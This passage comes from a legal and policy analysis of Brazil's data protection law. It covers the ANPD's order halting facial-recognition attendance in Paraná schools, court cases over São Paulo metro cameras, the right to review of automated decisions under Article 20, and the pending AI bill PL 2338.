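The finding on public policy is open to challenge. Article 11 allows "regulations" but does not specify who must issue them, so the department could argue that a published resolution qualifies. The ANPD anticipated this argument and held that the system would fail the necessity test even if the resolution were sufficient.

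That second finding is much stronger. The state's resolution let teachers take attendance by hand when the internet failed, so facial recognition was not indispensable. The state already had an online class register, which had addressed the cost of paper. The ANPD suggested that teachers could use that register, or that pupils could carry magnetic cards. Cards might be worse than facial recognition at preventing fraud, because pupils could lend them to each other, but a teacher who calls the names can see who is in the room.

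Accuracy was another problem. The ANPD cited research in which software compared children's faces with earlier photos of them. The software correctly verified 98.5% of the children when the photo was two years old, but only 71.3% when it was eight years old. The state kept biometric data for as long as a pupil was enrolled, which could be 14 years. Taking new photos every year would probably avoid most of this loss of accuracy, but would mean collecting still more data.

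*Brazil's Data Protection Agency Faces Landmark Test on Kids and Facial Recognition* (Ramiro, 2026) points out that school attendance is a condition of Bolsa Família, a cash benefit that reaches more than 20 million poor families. If facial recognition software wrongly marks a child absent often enough, the family could lose income.

The department listed security protections such as access controls and encryption but gave no evidence of how they worked. Its impact report dated from January 2021, more than two years before the system became permanent. It did not show how the state checked that Valid deleted pupils' photos or refrained from training its algorithms on them. The state also relied on a "biometric hash", a code derived from the face, and said nobody could turn this code back into the original image. The ANPD answered that such a code may still be used to single out a child or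 link records in different databases, so it remains sensitive data.

The last finding was obstruction, which the ANPD classes as a serious infraction. Despite repeated requests, the department never handed over its record of processing operations, which Article 37 requires every controller to keep.

ANPD's head of enforcement signed *Despacho Decisório nº 2/2026/SFI* (2026) on 4 August, and the agency published it two days later. It ordered the department to immediately stop all processing of pupils' biometric data for attendance, including by contractors, and to prove within ten working days that it had done so. It did not order the department to delete the existing data.

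Queiroz (2026) reports in *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* that the ANPD has since opened a sanctioning case and that the state has until 15 December 2026 to present its defence. The education department does not risk a fine because it is a public body. Queiroz also asks how the state will supervise its pupils' data once it has sold control of Celepar, given how little it could document while it owned the company.

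State prosecutors are separately suing the state and Valid. They argue that the forms parents signed mentioned attendance but did not properly explain that the school would use facial recognition to record it. Ramiro presents the ANPD's order as a result of that lawsuit, but the agency's file begins with a complaint it received in 2024.

### Cameras on the São Paulo metro

Courts had dealt with similar questions before the ANPD did. In 2018 ViaQuatro, the private operator of São Paulo's Line 4, installed platform doors with advertising screens. Cameras in the doors detected passengers' faces and estimated their sex, age and emotional reaction. Idec sued that August, asking for R$100 million in collective damages. The LGPD was not yet in force, so Idec relied mainly on consumer law and on the constitutional protection of privacy and image. Within weeks, a judge ordered ViaQuatro to switch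 the cameras off.

ViaQuatro argued that its system only detected faces and neither identified passengers nor stored their images. In May 2021 the trial court ruled against it because it had captured passengers' images for commercial purposes without their consent. The LGPD was in force by then, and the judge considered that merely detecting a face falls within the law's concept of biometric data. This is a broad reading, since Article 5 protects biometric data linked to a person and the system was not built to identify anyone.

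The court awarded R$100,000 in damages. In May 2023 the state appeal court raised this to R$500,000, half a percent of what Idec had asked for. It is unclear whether a further appeal has changed the result. The ruling against the cameras probably mattered more to advertisers than the damages did.

The São Paulo Metro, a state company that runs several of the city's lines, bought a surveillance system with facial recognition. In March 2022 public defenders, the consumer group Idec and other groups sued to stop it from using facial recognition and asked for at least R$42.8 million in damages. They argued that the Metro had no valid legal basis for processing the biometric data of millions of passengers, including children, and that errors would disproportionately affect black passengers. A judge barred facial recognition that month but let the Metro keep installing cameras. The appeal court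 lifted the ban later in 2022, and the Metro began using facial recognition in November. Both rulings were interim and did not award damages or decide whether the system was lawful.

The two cases differ in purpose as well as outcome. ViaQuatro wanted to measure reactions to advertisements, which is hard to justify as indispensable for any purpose in Article 11. The Metro could argue that it was protecting passengers, which is a stronger case for necessity and comes close to the LGPD's largest exemption.

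### The public-security exemption

Article 4 excludes from the LGPD any processing done exclusively for public security, national defence, state security, or the investigation and prosecution of crimes. It leaves these fields to a separate statute, which Congress has yet to pass. Police who scan a crowd for wanted people therefore do not need a legal basis from Article 11, and the ANPD cannot punish them or order them to stop. It can request an impact report and issue opinions or recommendations. Anyone the police stop because of a false match has to go to court for a remedy.

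A 2023 law requires biometric registration of fans at stadiums with more than 20,000 places. The ANPD (2025) reviewed how 30 football clubs did this and held that the LGPD fully covers them, because they collect facial data as part of selling tickets to consumers. The LGPD's public-security exemption may apply only later, if a club passes the data to the police. The ANPD's preliminary view was that registering children under 16 was unnecessary.

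The ANPD had less power over Estádio Seguro, a Justice Ministry project that uses facial recognition to find people with outstanding arrest warrants among ticket buyers. The ANPD made 23 recommendations and added more after the ministry responded. For example, it called for a formal rule authorising clubs to share fans' data with the police, and for a limit on how long the ministry keeps the data.

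The exemption applies only to processing done "exclusively" for the exempt purposes, and a transport company that uses the same cameras to manage crowds or find lost children has other purposes too. Article 4 also requires the future statute to limit processing to what is proportionate and strictly necessary, and to respect due process, the LGPD's general principles and people's rights. PL 2338 would separately restrict live biometric identification in public places.

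Courts can hold the police to the constitutional right to data protection. In September 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that federal bodies may share personal data with one another only for legitimate, specific and explicit purposes, and only as far as necessary. Sharing for intelligence work must serve a public interest and follow a formal procedure that judges can review. A police force that collects every passer-by's face in case it proves useful would struggle to meet those tests.

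Criminal procedure gives some further protection. In 2020 the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for questions of federal law, held that a witness's identification from a photograph cannot support a conviction on its own. Police ought to apply the same caution to software and treat a match as a lead to check. But the rule protects people at trial and does little for someone whom officers have already stopped in the street.

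## The right to review of automated decisions and the AI bill

Article 20 of the LGPD lets anyone request a review of a decision that affects their interests and is based solely on automated processing of their personal data. The English text in lgpd-brazil.info's *Right to Review Decisions Based on Automated Processing of Personal Data* expressly includes decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile.

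The controller must also explain the criteria and procedures behind the decision to anyone who asks, but can withhold trade and industrial secrets. If it withholds information for this reason, the ANPD may, but need not, audit the processing for discrimination. Such an audit could miss other serious errors. Article 20 sets no deadline for the review and does not suspend the decision during it.

People can use the right to review only if they know that software made the decision. Data Privacy Brasil (2026), commenting on a federal guide for AI users, pointed out that someone refused credit or a job often cannot tell. Companies and campaigners disagree about whether the LGPD requires controllers to disclose that they use AI.

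### When a decision is "solely" automated

If a bank's software rejects a loan application without any employee seeing it, Article 20 clearly applies. The bank would have to review the refusal and tell the applicant which criteria it used, such as income and payment history, though it could probably keep the exact weights secret. Part of this right is older than the LGPD. In 2015 the Superior Court of Justice held that consumers could ask which personal information went into a credit score and where it came from.

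The case is harder if the bank buys a score from a credit bureau and an employee makes the final decision. The bank can argue that a human decided, and the bureau can argue that it only supplied a number. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A Brazilian court could reach the same result more easily, because Article 20 expressly covers decisions that define a credit profile.

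Suppose a ride-hailing company's algorithm flags a driver for fraud and an employee approves the closure of the account. Article 20, read literally, does not apply because a person took part. But if the employee saw only the flag and approved hundreds like it that day, the software effectively made the decision.

The better test is whether the employee could have reached a different conclusion. That depends on what they saw, how long they had and whether they had the authority to overrule the algorithm. If they almost always agreed with the algorithm, that would be suspicious but not conclusive, because the algorithm might be accurate. Only the company has this evidence. The LGPD's accountability principle requires controllers to demonstrate compliance, so a company that kept no record of what its employee checked should probably lose the argument.

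### Whether the reviewer must be human

The LGPD of August 2018 gave people a right to review of automated decisions "by a natural person". Provisional Measure 869 deleted those words that December. When Congress converted the measure into a statute in 2019, it tried to restore human review in a new paragraph. Under that paragraph, the ANPD would set the details, taking into account each organisation's nature and size or the volume of its processing.

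President Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph on 8 July 2019. Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019) gives two main reasons: human review would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of startups, and it would disrupt credit risk analysis, which would reduce the supply of credit to consumers and affect inflation and monetary policy. Congress upheld the veto on 2 October. Serpro (2019), the federal government's IT company, explained that another machine could therefore carry out the review.

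The veto message's objection to making every automated decision open to human review was weaker than it seems, because companies would have had to review only the decisions that people contested, and the ANPD could have reduced the burden on startups. The concern about credit was more serious for lenders that refuse many applicants, although nobody knew how many would ask for a review.

This history is the best argument against interpreting the present text to require a human reviewer. The law once included that requirement, a later measure removed it, and an attempt to bring it back failed. A court that required human review in every case would be restoring a rule that the legislative process had rejected. Opponents also argue that human review costs money without reliably producing fairer decisions, because people are biased and tend to defer to the machine.

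The opposing argument starts from the word "review". If the bank in Salvador runs the same data through the same model, it will normally get the same answer, so the man gains nothing. A different model might catch some errors, but it cannot consider an explanation it has no way to process, such as an employer's letter about a missed salary payment. Removing a general duty to use human reviewers also does not prohibit human review, or excuse a review that cannot correct a mistake.

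The second argument supports a right to a human reviewer in some cases, but not in all. Under this reading, the controller may use a machine as long as the review can address the actual objection. In many disputed cases that would mean using a human reviewer, at least until companies can show that an automated one does the job as well.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter than the LGPD because it generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The LGPD allows solely automated decisions and offers a review afterwards, but its threshold for review is lower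 because the decision only has to affect the person's interests.

### The driver and the 99 app

The leading Brazilian case concerns a driver whom the ride-hailing app 99 removed from its platform. On 18 June 2024 the Superior Court of Justice's Third Panel decided the driver's appeal, REsp 2.135.783, in a ruling written by Justice Nancy Andrighi. The panel held that the information behind the removal was the driver's personal data, so the LGPD applied, and that drivers could request review of automated decisions about their professional profile under Article 20. It also held that the platform had to tell the driver the reasons for the removal.

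The panel nevertheless ruled against the driver, holding that a platform may suspend someone immediately for sufficiently serious conduct and hear their defence later. The platform, 99, had considered the driver's explanation and concluded that the driver had broken its rules. The panel did not find this abusive.

Lower courts have relied on this reasoning to side with platforms that gave notice and reviewed their decisions internally. In one case, a platform had warned a driver about a high cancellation rate and offered a review after closing the account. In another, a judge accepted the permanent closure of an account that the company had linked to fraudulent profiles during a facial recognition check.

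These rulings give drivers a right to reasons and a hearing, which matters when an account is someone's income. They give less protection against a bad algorithm, because a court that asks whether the platform replied to the driver may never find out whether anyone re-examined the match or the fraud score. The 2024 ruling also did not settle whether the reviewer must be human.

### The ANPD's consultation

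The ANPD asked the public about AI and Article 20 between November 2024 and January 2025. It received 124 contributions, 70 of them from people who said they were answering on behalf of an organisation that processes personal data. It sorted the answers into points of agreement and disagreement in Technical Note 12/2025, without adopting a position (ANPD, 2025).

Respondents broadly agreed that:

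- a human must play a meaningful part for a decision to fall outside Article 20, and cannot merely endorse the algorithm's result;
- a risk to someone's rights is enough to trigger a review, even if no violation has occurred;
- people need to understand the reasons for a decision well enough to challenge it, but not necessarily the technical workings of the model.

Furtado, in *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions*, adds that several respondents wanted a reviewer who could understand the decision's logic and reverse it if necessary.

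Respondents agreed less than the note's headings suggest. The note lists the possibility of review by a qualified person among the shared requirements, but it also reports a dispute over whether the law requires human review. Some respondents said that Congress had deliberately left that requirement out, and one warned the ANPD against creating a parallel expectation with no basis in the LGPD. Others wanted human review of any automated decision that affects someone's life, even slightly.

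Respondents also disagreed about which decisions Article 20 should cover. Some would limit it to high-risk decisions and exclude profiling for targeted advertising. Two argued that it should include intermediate steps that influence a later decision, while others replied that such steps affect nobody by themselves. That reply is unconvincing because a low score from the credit bureau can decide the outcome before the bank's employee opens the file.

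Respondents had a similar dispute over generative AI. Some argued that a language model makes no decision because it only predicts the next word or phrase. That argument is reasonable when a chatbot suggests a recipe, but not when an employer lets the same model reject job applicants, because how the model is used matters more than how it works.

On trade secrets, respondents generally accepted that a company could describe its criteria without publishing its formulas. Some proposed audits to check whether a claim of secrecy was genuine. Article 20 provides only for audits for discrimination, so a company can currently make a weak claim of secrecy with little risk.

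No regulation has followed. *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026) describes the interpretation of Article 20 as a central part of the ANPD's current AI project. But the ANPD (2026) proposed moving the guidelines on automated decisions, including human review, to its next agenda. The draft *Agenda Regulatória 2027-2028* schedules an impact analysis for the first half of 2028 and a consultation for the second, with no date for final approval. A separate rule on data subjects' rights, due in early 2027, could set procedures and deadlines for Article 20 requests sooner.

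The ANPD is also studying these questions through a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test AI systems under its supervision. The first cycle began in March 2026 with three companies and focuses on algorithmic transparency. It could give the agency examples of explanations that people understand and companies can afford to provide. But three companies are a small sample, and because they volunteered, they are probably more cooperative than the companies that most need supervision.

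### What PL 2338 would add

PL 2338, the general AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024, would create an express right to human review. It would also protect people whose data the system never used.

| | Article 20 of the LGPD | PL 2338 (Senate text) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use the right | The data subject | Any person or group affected by the AI system |
| Systems covered | Any solely automated processing of personal data, with or without AI | High-risk AI systems, for the rights in the rows below |
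| Outputs covered | Decisions | Decisions, recommendations and predictions |
| Explanation | Criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets | An explanation of the output, subject to trade secrets |
| Contestation | A request for review | A right to contest the output and request review |
| Human review | Not expressly required | Required for decisions, taking account of context, risk and the state of the art |

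The bill would also give people a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system, whatever its level of risk, with a narrow exception for cybersecurity. That would help people who do not know they have anything to contest, although people who know they are interacting with AI may still not know that it is being used to make a decision about them.

The driver would benefit most. The Senate's list of high-risk uses includes systems that manage workers or end their contracts, and the bill covers recommendations as well as decisions. The driver could therefore demand an explanation of the fraud flag even if an employee had genuinely considered it. The loan applicant's position is less certain and may depend on whether a court or regulator treats the loan as an essential private service.

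A company could still argue that the "state of the art" makes human review unnecessary because an automated reviewer is more accurate than a person. This argument will probably become stronger as models improve, and the Senate text sets no minimum accuracy for the automated reviewer.

The bill would leave Article 20 of the LGPD in place, so people could still have a right to review of decisions made by simple automated rules that are not AI, or by AI systems outside the high-risk list. If both laws applied, a purely automated review might satisfy Article 20 but breach the AI law, so a careful company would follow the AI law's stricter rule.

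PL 2338 refers to the LGPD for the protection of personal data and lets a company combine the bill's algorithmic impact assessment with the LGPD's data protection impact report. Both documents would cover matters such as the system's purpose, risks and safeguards, but the algorithmic assessment also has to cover harm that does not involve personal data. The bill's maximum fine is the same as the LGPD's. A company that used a system to make unlawful decisions could face proceedings under both laws, and the authorities would need to avoid punishing the same conduct twice.

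### The ANPD as coordinator

The Senate text makes the ANPD the coordinator of a national system for regulating AI. Sector regulators such as the Central Bank would keep responsibility for AI in their own fields, while the ANPD would issue general rules and supervise areas with no regulator. For the loan applicant, this could mean the Central Bank sets the detailed rules for the bank's model and the ANPD handles his rights over his data.

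This arrangement has a constitutional problem because only the president may propose a law that gives new functions to an executive body, and PL 2338 came from a senator. President Temer vetoed the original data protection authority on similar grounds in 2018. Under the Supreme Court's case law, the president cannot fix this defect by signing the bill. In December 2025 the executive therefore sent Congress a complementary bill on the governance system, including the ANPD's role. If Congress passed PL 2338 without that bill, the rights might survive, but a challenger could attack the powers of the body meant to enforce them.

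The complementary bill does not resolve doubts about the ANPD's capacity. The agency has a backlog of sanctioning cases and has postponed its own rules on AI. Supporters can fairly reply that sector regulators would share the work and that the ANPD already has to deal with AI under the LGPD, but reviewing impact assessments across the economy would still require more staff.

### Objections and delay

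Companies object to the bill mainly because of its cost, much as the government did in 2019. The Senate text addresses part of this objection by limiting human review to high-risk systems and allowing for context. The bill would still impose costs, particularly on small companies that have to classify their systems and document the risks, but high-risk systems are also the most likely to cause someone to lose a job or a public benefit.

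Digital rights groups, by contrast, complain that senators removed social networks' recommendation systems from the high-risk list before the vote. As a result, users would not get the full set of rights against some of the most widely used algorithms in the country. Supporters of the change worried about regulating speech through an AI law. Decrees of May 2026 partly fill the gap by requiring platforms to manage and report on systemic risks, but they do not give each user a right to an explanation.

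Some respondents to the ANPD's consultation argued that the agency should wait for PL 2338 before making its own rules. That was reasonable when the bill had just passed the Senate, but it is less convincing now that the bill has been delayed. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported in June that the Chamber was still drafting its text and that its president, Hugo Motta, wanted to talk to the Senate before moving ahead. An agreement matters because any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate.

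In July the Chamber postponed its vote on the AI bill until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). In August, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still named Aguinaldo Ribeiro as the deputy in charge of the bill. At a debate covered in Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026), specialists and government representatives said the law should protect journalism and authors' copyright without blocking innovation.

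As of December 2026, PL 2338 is still in the Chamber. It will not lapse when the new Congress takes office in February 2027, because the Chamber's rules exempt bills that came from the Senate. In June, the science and technology committee approved a narrower bill on the rights of AI consumers. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that this bill also includes a right to human review of automated decisions.
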